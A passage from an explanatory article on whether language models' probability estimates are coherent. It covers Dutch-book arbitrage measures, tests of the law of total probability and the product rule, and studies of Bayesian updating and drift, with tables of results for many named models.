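1. List the possible outcomes, here the four ranges, and record M = 1 if an outcome belongs to an event and M = 0 if not.
2. Choose a stake b for each event, positive to buy tickets at the model's probability p and negative to sell them. In a given outcome, the bet earns b × (M − p).
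3. Add up the earnings from all 14 bets in each outcome and take the lowest of the four totals. This is the guaranteed profit.
4. Find the stakes that make the guaranteed profit as large as possible, while the sizes of all the stakes sum to at most 1.

The result is the arbitrage profit, the largest gain per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee. The limit in the fourth step is necessary because a bettor could otherwise double the profit by doubling every stake.

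In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z was between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it was between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it was between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. If these probabilities were used as betting prices, a bettor could therefore profit by buying bets on the two smaller ranges and selling a bet on the full range.

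| Outcome | Buy "−1 to 0" at 0.4000 | Buy "0 to 1" at 0.3833 | Sell "−1 to 1" at 0.8167 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z between −1 and 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| z between 0 and 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Any other z | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

These bets use three full tickets. Limiting the total stake to 1 means trading a third of each ticket, so the guaranteed profit is 0.0111.

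Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit is also the smallest amount by which each answer must be free to move, up or down, for the whole set to become coherent. In the example, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, so the parts sum to the whole, apart from rounding. They note that nobody can trade on the model's forecasts, and they treat the profit purely as a measure of incoherence.

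The model they studied in most detail was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimals can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

Fourteen other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered the same questions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with a mean profit of 0.1994. For Mistral to be coherent on a typical stock-day, at least one of its 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points.

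Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. This is partly because correcting one of the 14 answers by 0.2 may improve the Brier score by as little as 0.003. The more coherent models were still usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Some of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, which may have included some of the returns. This could distort the comparison of accuracy, and also of coherence, since a model that had memorized every return would be perfectly coherent.

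Incoherence can reveal poor calibration before anyone knows the outcomes. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows that if a model's answers to every question are calibrated, its average answers over many cases must be coherent, because each average then equals the frequency of its event. In an audit that Kato cites, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave three mutually exclusive labels probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. The frequencies of exclusive labels can't sum to more than 1, so the answers for at least one label must be miscalibrated. A single incoherent pair of answers doesn't prove miscalibration. Jev's documentation included an example in which the answers to a question and its negation summed to 1.19, and Kato points out that this is compatible with the documentation's claim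 that the model is calibrated.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about combinations of events. When they showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once, its answers about each stock became less coherent. Adding 16 questions about both stocks together, one for each pair of ranges, raised the profit by another 0.0024. Questions that linked returns on different days had a similar effect.

Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, because a bettor can ignore the new tickets, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size. One kind of set contained every joint event that makes up a single range, for example stock A between 0 and 1 combined with each of stock B's four ranges. The other kind spread its joint events over different ranges, so no group of their probabilities had to sum to a known total. The first kind produced 0.0010 more profit for two stocks and 0.0021 more for two days. GPT-OSS-120B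 is therefore less coherent when more logical relations connect the questions, even when the number of questions is the same.

### Effects of wording and irrelevant context

The prompt can also make a model more or less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar varied one part of the prompt at a time, again with GPT-OSS-120B and the 14 next-day events.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on arbitrage profit |
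|---|---|
| State how often returns fell in each range over the 60 days | Lower |
| Tell the model to count these frequencies, start from them and then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement in one query | Lower |
| Ask about two events in one query, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
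| Ask about all 14 events in one query | Close to zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Higher for most notes |

The first two rows are surprising when compared, because a model that counted correctly would get the same frequencies that the first prompt supplies. This may be because the model has to count again in every session and might miscount, or adjust the result, differently each time.

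Averaging helps little because there is little random variation to remove. Although GPT-OSS-120B sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, 95% of them were identical in all five runs. Goldstein's argument that sampling makes language models incoherent may apply to other models, but it explains little of the incoherence here, most of which must come from something that changes with the question.

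Asking about all 14 events together reduced the profit to about the level that rounding would cause. This shows that the model can produce coherent probabilities, but not that it had them before it began to write. When it reaches the union of two events, it can add the probabilities it has already written for them, such as 0.40 and 0.38.

The seven irrelevant notes supposedly came from the person requesting the forecast. They mentioned a morning coffee, a phone battery at 70%, savings invested in the company, fear, optimism, a love of gambling, and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Andrews and Sarkar report that every note except the one about gambling significantly increased incoherence. The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant context could raise the profit about tenfold.

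A slight pull towards 0.70 could produce an increase of this size. Suppose the model would give an event 0.40 and its complement 0.60, and each answer moves a tenth of the way to 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked. The Bayesian Sampler's pull towards one half would leave the total at 1.

Some of the notes are better tests than others. Someone's optimism might be evidence that the stock will rise, so it could rightly change the forecast, but the answers should have changed together and stayed coherent because the same note accompanied all 14 questions. The gut feeling is harder to interpret. The person gives 70% to an event in one session and 70% to its complement in another, so a model that treated the feeling as evidence would have different information in each session. The phone battery is the clearest test,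 because a battery level has no bearing on any of the events.

These results come from one model and one kind of question. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because it had seemed especially coherent in earlier trials, and they have not shown that the other models would keep their ranking under different prompts. The baseline profit also depends on the question. When they asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, it was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the next-day figure.

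### From answers to beliefs

Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. Matta and colleagues argue that incoherent responses could be distorted reports of coherent credences. A model with poor beliefs or none could also give coherent responses, since answering 50% to everything passes the checks on negations and paraphrases. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence, but also near-total confidence on most questions. Some of that coherence came from the extreme answers, because answers of 1 and 0 to a question and its negation sum to 1.

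A Dutch book also counts against a forecaster only if she set all the prices herself. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each set of questions, since it is unclear whether its probabilities should agree across roles. Andrews and Sarkar do this by telling the model in every session that it is a forecaster. Each session is still a separate instance, though, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation might produce its own agent. If so, the Dutch book shows that 14 agents disagree, but it doesn't show that any of them is irrational, just as none of the physicians in Tel Aviv contradicted themselves. But these agents have the same weights, role and evidence, so if they disagree as much as Mistral's do, it is hard to say what credence the model itself has about the stock.

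Models' answers also agree less across different ways of asking than within one. Jev gave one question a probability of 0.22 when the user asked for a single probability, but gave "yes" only 0.01 when the user asked it to choose between yes and no. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found their answers nearly coherent within one format, but bets that combined formats or used negations guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

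Dragonevskiy argues that training by log loss can produce such differences even when the training succeeds completely. Suppose half the training texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The author who asserts it writes formally 80% of the time, and the one who denies it 20% of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 0.80 by asking formally, buy it back for 0.20 by asking informally, and keep 0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

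A user chooses a style for reasons unrelated to the claim, so the style of a question is no evidence about its answer. Dragonevskiy does accept that it is rational for the model to use style when predicting the training texts, because style is evidence about who wrote a text.

The argument explains why one claim can get different probabilities in two styles, but not why probabilities would be incoherent within a single style, because a weighted average of two authors' coherent probabilities is itself coherent. Andrews and Sarkar's basic questions about a stock differ only in the event named, so the incoherence in the answers needs another explanation. Dragonevskiy attributes such violations to limits in what a model can represent, especially when a question contains a negation.

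## Does a direct answer agree with the model's own breakdown of the problem?

A forecaster can often reach a probability in two ways. She can judge the event directly, or she can list the possible states of some hidden factor, judge the event under each state, and average the results. The law of total probability requires both methods to give the same number:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

X is the event, z is a possible state of the hidden factor, and Σ means adding up over those states. A person who draws all her answers from one probability distribution over possible worlds always satisfies this law, because both sides of the equation add up the probabilities of the same worlds. If she instead uses a separate rule of thumb for each question, the two sides may not match, which would expose her to a Dutch book.

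Paleka and colleagues included a version of this rule among their ten checks, using a second event that the questions named. Potash makes the test harder by using a latent variable, which the direct question doesn't mention and the model has to infer. He designed it with a planned system from the research organization LawZero in mind. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call that system's direct answers "potentially incoherent" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

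One of Potash's items concerns the claim that an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. According to the prompt, 30% of claims like this one are true, 65% of sources are careful, and careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Three sources have reported on the claim. One that was right in all five of its earlier reports says the plant will close. The other two, including the Vigoum Gazette, say it won't. The hidden factor is whether the Gazette is careful, and the correct probabilities are as follows.

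| The Gazette is | Probability | Probability of closure in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.258 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Careless | 0.742 | 0.374 | 0.278 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.307 |

The correct direct answer is therefore 0.307. But a model can pass the test with wrong numbers. Suppose it gives the Gazette a 0.40 chance of being careful, and puts the probability of closure at 0.20 if the Gazette is careful and 0.50 if it is careless. These answers combine to 0.38, so the model passes if its direct answer is also 0.38 and fails if its direct answer is 0.31, even though 0.31 is much closer to the correct answer.

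### Potash's test items

Potash used four families of items.

| Family | What the prompt contains | Hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports from one to three sources and their track records | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults it has |
| Causal | A table of counts, for example of batteries charged slowly or quickly | A factor that affects both the treatment and the result, such as the production line |
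| HoVer | A claim made up of several linked parts, with reports on each part | Whether the linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

The HoVer items come from an existing dataset of claims that take several steps to verify. Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced all the names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. Every family except the causal one has a full version, which states every probability, and a qualitative version, which uses phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

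The model received each question in a separate call, so no answer could influence another. The textile item needs five calls: one for closure, two for the Gazette's possible kinds, and two for closure given each kind. Potash kept only items in which the hidden factor makes a substantial difference and the main probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because almost any model would pass items with probabilities near 0 or 1. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered 90 items with a hidden factor to infer and 5 causal items.

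The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the assembled one. If the direct answer is 0.31 and the assembled answer is 0.38, the residual is −0.31. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

### Separating wording noise from persistent incoherence

The three wordings that Potash used to separate passing disagreement from persistent disagreement begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". He models the residual for item i under wording k as

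r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

where μ(i) is the item's lasting residual and e(i, k) is noise with variance σ². The variance among an item's three residuals, averaged over all items, estimates σ². The average of an item's three residuals still contains some noise, with a variance of σ²/3, so Potash subtracts that amount:

persistent residual = √(average of r̄(i)² − σ²/3)

Here r̄(i) is the item's average residual over the three wordings, and a negative value under the root is set to zero. The hypothetical models below show what the formula distinguishes.

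| Pattern of errors | Residuals, item 1 | Residuals, item 2 | Wording noise | Persistent residual | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors change with the wording | +0.3, −0.3, 0 | 0, +0.3, −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Same error on every item | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Opposite errors on different items | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Potash asked each wording only once, so his "rewording noise" also includes random variation between repeats of the same prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for separating this variation from the effect of wording, which requires several calls per wording. The difference matters because a model with a stable credence can still give randomly scattered reports, but an answer that depends on whether the question uses "how likely" or "what is the probability" violates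 extensionality.

### Results for seven models

The mean residual in this table is the average absolute residual over the 90 items in their first wording. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] | 0.34 | 500 |
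| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] | 0.64 | 1,100 |

On average, the direct and assembled answers differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap between GPT and Opus was not statistically significant, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

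GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar wording noise. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the disagreement. Gemini's scatter around nonzero values, which averaging would not remove. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the two models' confidence intervals for the residuals that would remain after averaging overlap widely. The intervals are based on only 83 comparisons from 57 items, and in the study, Potash describes them as wide.

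DeepSeek's answers agreed almost exactly on most items, with a median residual of 0.013, but disagreed persistently on a few. Those few items raise its persistent residual above its mean residual, because the persistent residual squares the errors and so gives large ones more weight.

Every model came close to full coherence on the source and diagnostic items that stated all the probabilities, with mean residuals of at most 0.055. Translating words into numbers caused little trouble by itself, since six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on the qualitative diagnostic items. The largest residuals were 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, both on the qualitative HoVer items. In those items, the event is a claim whose parts must all be true, and the model has to connect them.

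On the causal items, the only failures were one answer each from DeepSeek and GLM, both on the same item. It asked how batteries would perform if someone charged them slowly, or quickly, regardless of production line, which is different from how batteries charged that way have performed. DeepSeek's answers to the component questions combined to exactly 0.605, the correct probability of a battery keeping its capacity. Its direct answer was 0.6735, the frequency among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. DeepSeek had apparently answered a question about a different event, so the mismatch is weak evidence of conflicting beliefs about the batteries.

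### Could one distortion explain the errors?

For most models, the persistent errors differed from item to item instead of sharing a direction. The average shift was +0.14 for Haiku and −0.11 for Gemini. For every model except GLM, it accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual. Potash concludes that no fixed correction would remove the errors.

This doesn't rule out a single distortion that affects every reported probability. Suppose a model has coherent credences, but the Bayesian Sampler pulls each report towards one half, with the same 10 samples and β of 1 as before. In both items below, the hidden factor has a 0.1 probability of being present.

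| Credence in X if the factor is present | Credence in X if it is absent | Reported direct answer | Answer assembled from reports | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.74 | +0.21 |

The distortion is the same throughout, but the residuals have opposite signs and nearly cancel. A fairer test of the noisy-report hypothesis would correct each answer before calculating the residuals.

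The items with stated probabilities are evidence against this explanation, because a distortion that affected all reports should have appeared there too. Any common distortion must affect how the models judge uncertain evidence, not how they write down numbers.

### Large residuals and wrong answers

Models were less accurate where they were less coherent. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for direct answers with a residual above 0.5 as for those with a residual of at most 0.1.

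Part of this connection is arithmetic. If the direct and assembled answers differ by 1.0 in log-odds, at least one of them must be 0.5 or more from the truth. A user could therefore treat a large residual as a warning without knowing the correct answer, but would not know which number to trust. When a model's residual exceeded 0.5, its assembled answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all comparisons, each model's assembled answer was closer less than half the time.

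In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate something about a whole population and about smaller and smaller groups within it, then combined the group estimates. The combined estimates often matched data from real people better than the direct estimates did. Wolf and colleagues infer that models have information about the groups that they do not reliably use when they answer about the whole population. Breaking the question down helped less with Potash's items, perhaps because their prompts contain all the relevant evidence.

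Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found that splitting a choice into steps can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the system. Joy tested Jev, the commercial model from Kato's example, and an open model called Laya on 2,500 texts. Each system first chose directly among specific labels, then chose a broad category, and then chose a label assuming each category in turn. On a set of customer requests with 150 labels, multiplying the category and label probabilities instead of using the direct choice reduced Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. Jev's direct label choices also implied different category probabilities from the ones it reported when choosing a category, and an average of 35% of the probability would have had to move between categories for the two to match.

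One request in Joy's data asked for help with paying an electricity bill. Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00 when it chose directly. When it chose a category, it favoured "utility" and gave 0 to "banking", where the dataset files bill payments, so the assembled probability of "pay bill" was 0. The two answers seem to differ more over the meaning of "utility" than over what the customer wanted. Joy adds that telling a model to assume a category changes both its instructions and its choices, so claims about a model's beliefs need further evidence. Potash's results have a similar limitation because he phrased the condition in only one way, as something the model also learns from a completely reliable check. A different phrasing, such as "assume", might give different residuals.

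Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but differences between companies' models could explain that. Potash therefore also compared the three wordings of each item within each model, which keeps the difficulty constant. No model showed a correlation between reasoning length and residual size that differed reliably from zero.

### Two-step questions

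Matta and colleagues tested a related rule, the product rule, on questions that take two steps, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model the whole question, the first step alone, and the second step with the correct answer to the first provided. Under the product rule, confidence in the whole should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second given the first.

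When Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 runs that gave the same answer, the model's confidence in its direct answer differed by 0.257 on average from the product of its confidences in the two steps. When the model wrote its confidence as a number, the difference was only 0.060, but this was because nearly all the numbers were close to 1, so their products were too. Matta and colleagues also argue that the second step is strictly easier than the whole question once the first answer is known, so a model should never be more confident about the whole question than about that step. With the measure based on 16 runs, the model was more confident about the whole question on 31% of questions.

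However, a coherent model can break both rules. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Smith directed a film and 10% confident that Jones did, and Jones actually directed it. The model gives a probability of 0.95 that Smith was born in Canada and 0.60 that Jones was born in Ireland, and it is sure that Jones was not born in Canada. When asked where the film's director was born, it answers "Canada" with a confidence of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. After the experimenter names Jones as the director, it answers "Ireland" with a confidence of 0.60. The drop is reasonable because the model has learned that its first answer was probably based on the wrong director.

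The product rule, as Matta and colleagues apply it, would require a confidence of 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 in the whole answer, far below 0.855. This includes only the case in which Jones is the director, whereas the law of total probability also includes the case in which Smith is. Some of the reported violations may therefore be reasonable responses to a surprising fact. Matta and colleagues could reduce this problem by using only questions whose first step the model already answers correctly. Potash avoids it by asking about every state of the hidden factor.

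### Are separate prompts estimates of one probability?

All these tests compare answers from separate calls. Matta and colleagues defend this by arguing that separate prompts create separate estimators of probabilities over the same set of possible worlds. They compare a model to a person who says in one conversation how likely rain is, and in another how likely it is to be both rainy and cold. The second probability still can't be higher than the first, even though the conversations are different.

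The argument shows that the rules of probability apply to the answers taken together, since the answers all concern the same world. Anyone who combines them therefore has reason to want them coherent. But the argument doesn't show that the answers estimate a credence, because they could do so only if the model had one. Matta and colleagues accept this. They treat the single probability function as an ideal to compare the model with, and do not assume that the model has such a function.

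They suggest that researchers can attribute incoherence to a model's beliefs if the measurement method gives the same result for paraphrases. Their own method, based on 16 runs, fails this test because its results for two phrasings of the same question differed by 0.163 on average. By their own criterion, they can't tell whether the incoherence comes from the model's beliefs or from the measurement.

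The comparison with a person works because she has a memory and other lasting states that both conversations draw on, and because she would normally change one of her answers if someone pointed out the conflict. Two instances of a model share only their weights and whatever text both prompts contain. If they receive different information, each instance's answers can be coherent and still conflict with the other's. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes this failure in systems whose components each receive only part of a problem. Potash's prompts avoid this problem by giving every call the same records. Dragonevskiy's example of a model that answers formal and informal questions differently shows that shared weights are not enough to make answers consistent either.

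Successful prediction would better justify treating a model's answers as estimates of the same probabilities. An experimenter could infer one set of probabilities from some of the answers, use it to predict the rest, and check that the prediction errors are no larger than the variation caused by rewording the questions. The HoVer items suit this test because they break down the same event in two ways, by whether the linking part of the claim is true and by whether a source is careful. If both breakdowns gave 0.46 and the direct answer was 0.60, the direct answer would probably be the distorted one. If all three differed under every wording, there would be little reason to think they estimated the same probability.

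On items that state all the probabilities, even accurate predictions would not rule out the construction hypothesis, because a model can calculate each answer afresh and still be coherent. The qualitative items are more informative. In one, a pump has one of three faults, and the prompt describes how often each fault produces a symptom only in words such as "usually" or "rarely". To stay coherent, a model has to convert those words into compatible numbers in seven separate calls. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual on the qualitative diagnostic items was 0.04, so something in its processing must be stable from call to call. That could be a credence about the pump or a fixed habit of reading "usually" as, say, 75%.

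## Do models revise their probabilities as new evidence requires?

Potash gave each model the same evidence in every call. Adding evidence between two questions makes the test harder, because a stable belief should then change by an amount that the model's earlier answers determine.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose the analyst has a credence of 0.70 in a rate cut when she learns that inflation fell sharply last month. She thinks that such news has a probability of 0.6 if the bank is about to cut and 0.2 if it isn't. Her new credence, the posterior, follows from Bayes' rule:

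P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis that the bank will cut, and E is the news. P(E) is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48, so her posterior is 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875. Her prior odds were 7 to 3, and the news is three times as probable if the bank will cut as if it won't, so her posterior odds are 7 to 1. On the log-odds scale, this news adds ln 3, or about 1.1, whatever her starting point.

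Her probability has changed, but her judgments about how inflation and rate cuts are related have not. If she moved to 0.95 instead, she would contradict at least one of the three judgments she started with. If she learned something equally probable with or without a cut, such as a football result, she should stay at 0.70.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested both requirements by adding passages to science questions and recording the models' stated confidence.

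| Passage added | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| Supports the correct answer | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Belongs to a different question | 0.714 | 0.861 |
| Contradicts the correct answer | 0.827 | 0.875 |

Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should, but irrelevant passages lowered it more than contradictory ones did. The comparison is imperfect because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and a passage could change the answer. In one illustration, a question about animal cells comes with a passage about flat tyres, and the model answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1. That figure is its confidence in the new answer, so it doesn't show whether confidence in the original answer fell.

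### Drift without new evidence

Bayes' rule also requires the analyst's current credence to equal the average of the credences she might hold after the inflation report, weighted by their probabilities. If the report does not show a sharp fall, her credence should drop to 0.28 / 0.52 = 0.54. Before the report, she gives a 48% chance to ending at 0.875 and a 52% chance to ending at 0.54, so the average is 0.70, her current credence. A sequence of predictions is a martingale if each prediction equals the expected value of the next.

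Experimenters can test language models for the same property by having them generate data and then predict what comes next:

E[θ(n+k) given A(1), …, A(n)] = θ(n)

Here θ(n) is the model's probability distribution for the next item after n items, and E is an average over everything the model might generate in the next k steps. Simulated data contain no new information about the world, so the model's predictions should not drift on average. Someone who regards every bias of a coin as equally likely gives the next toss a 1/2 chance of heads. If she imagines that toss landing heads, her probability of heads on the following toss becomes 2/3, and if she imagines tails, it becomes 1/3. The average is still 1/2. A model that also started at 1/2 but moved to 0.8 after generating a head and 0.4 after generating a tail would average 0.6, so its prediction would have drifted without any new evidence.

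In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call this "introspective hallucination". They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the other 50. If the property fails, the forecast for a patient can depend on whether the company simulates that patient first or last, even though the order carries no information.

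Falck and colleagues gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a sequence of 50 random zeros and ones to continue. Continuations of 25 items mostly stayed within the range a Bayesian model would produce, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 items left that range more often, and with normally distributed numbers every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. They also point out that small lapses accumulate. With a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, 22% of 25-item sequences and 63% of 100-item sequences would contain at least one, so drift over long sequences is weaker evidence against Bayesian learning than drift over short ones.

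Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, and read its exact probabilities for the options each time. On a set of common-sense questions, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early drift disappeared when they placed five answers from ordinary, separate calls in the prompt. They infer that the model has a coherent "true" belief state but cannot reach it immediately.

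Kim, Lee and colleagues' accuracy figures make this hard to accept. When they treated the answer frequencies in long sequences as the model's settled belief, it was right on 50% of the common-sense questions, compared with 78% when they asked the model directly. With the five added answers, accuracy returned to 78%. The settled distribution therefore depends heavily on which answers come first in the prompt. The researchers suggest a feedback loop, in which the model bases the variety of its next answers on the list of past answers.

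A martingale also doesn't require a belief. Suppose an urn holds one red and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2 and becomes 2/3 or 1/3 after the first draw, as in the coin example, and on average it doesn't change from one draw to the next.

### How far models move

A more direct test compares a model's change of mind with the change its own probabilities call for. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used short texts in which a speaker names, for example, a favourite author. Let c1 be "Jane Austen", c2 "William Shakespeare", and x the evidence that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The two quantities are

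expected change = ln [P(x given c1) / P(x given c2)]

observed change = ln [P(c1 given x) / P(c2 given x)] − ln [P(c1) / P(c2)]

Separate instances of the model gave the probabilities before the evidence, the probabilities of the evidence, and the probabilities after it. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes in probability, and here it was calculated over 6,460 comparisons. The table lists the smaller model in each family first, then the larger one.

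| Family | Parameters, billions | Coefficient | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14, 1.6 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.33 | 64%, 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21, 12 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.40 | 64%, 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7, 10 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.35 | 70%, 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2, 8 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.46 | 74%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1, 15 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.48 | 74%, 76% |

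Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the changes in probability are the right size. A model that always updated half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because the main alternative, average squared error, gives a perfect score to a model that assigns every token the same probability and so never updates.

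The slope measures the size of the changes and should be 1. Qwen's slope was 0.48, so evidence that should move a model from 0.50 to 0.80 would move it only to about 0.66. Imran and colleagues suspect this is partly because their evidence phrases were much less probable as text than the names were. A constant slope would fit the noisy-report hypothesis, since an experimenter could correct for it. But with a correlation of 0.74, that correction would leave about 45% of the variation in Qwen's changes unexplained. The models were also small and had no chat training, so these figures may not apply to the assistants people use.

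Models can also revise their probabilities too little in games. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B during poker games. The probabilities were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to a posterior that also accounted for the opponent's actions.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, treat a model as an information processing rule, a procedure that turns a prior (the probabilities before the evidence) and a likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) into a posterior. Arnold Zellner showed in 1988 that, on a standard measure of information, Bayes' rule is the only such procedure that loses no information. The "information processing gap" is a model's deviation from Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues computed it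 by asking models for their own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplying them, and comparing the result with the posteriors the models gave. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that this kind of loss measures agreement with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

When the evidence was presented in some ways, the models revised their probabilities almost as Bayes' rule requires. Other presentations seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. For example, suppose a model states the analyst's three numbers, which imply 0.875, but answers 0.80 when asked directly. If banks cut rates 78% of the time after such news, 0.80 is the better forecast, even though it is inconsistent with the three numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Their result also suggests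 that the stated priors and likelihoods don't fully describe the belief behind the direct answer, because they leave out something that answer draws on.

### Separate chats and a single chat

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the probabilities models gave when each question had its own chat with those they gave when previous questions and answers stayed in view. The researchers wrote variants of ForecastBench questions about future events to test three rules, with ten scenarios for each. Equivalent wordings should get equal probabilities, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, and a stricter threshold should never get a higher probability than a looser one. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B.

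| Model | Question and answer | Related question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | A Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028: 50% | A non-Democrat wins: 55% |
| Gemini | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75% of Donbass: 80% |
| Gemini | At least 1,000 deaths in conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches "four figures": 10% |
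| Gemma | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 15% | China does not: 80% |
| Qwen | Nvidia's shares close below $140 on some day in 2026: 30% | Below $130: 60% |

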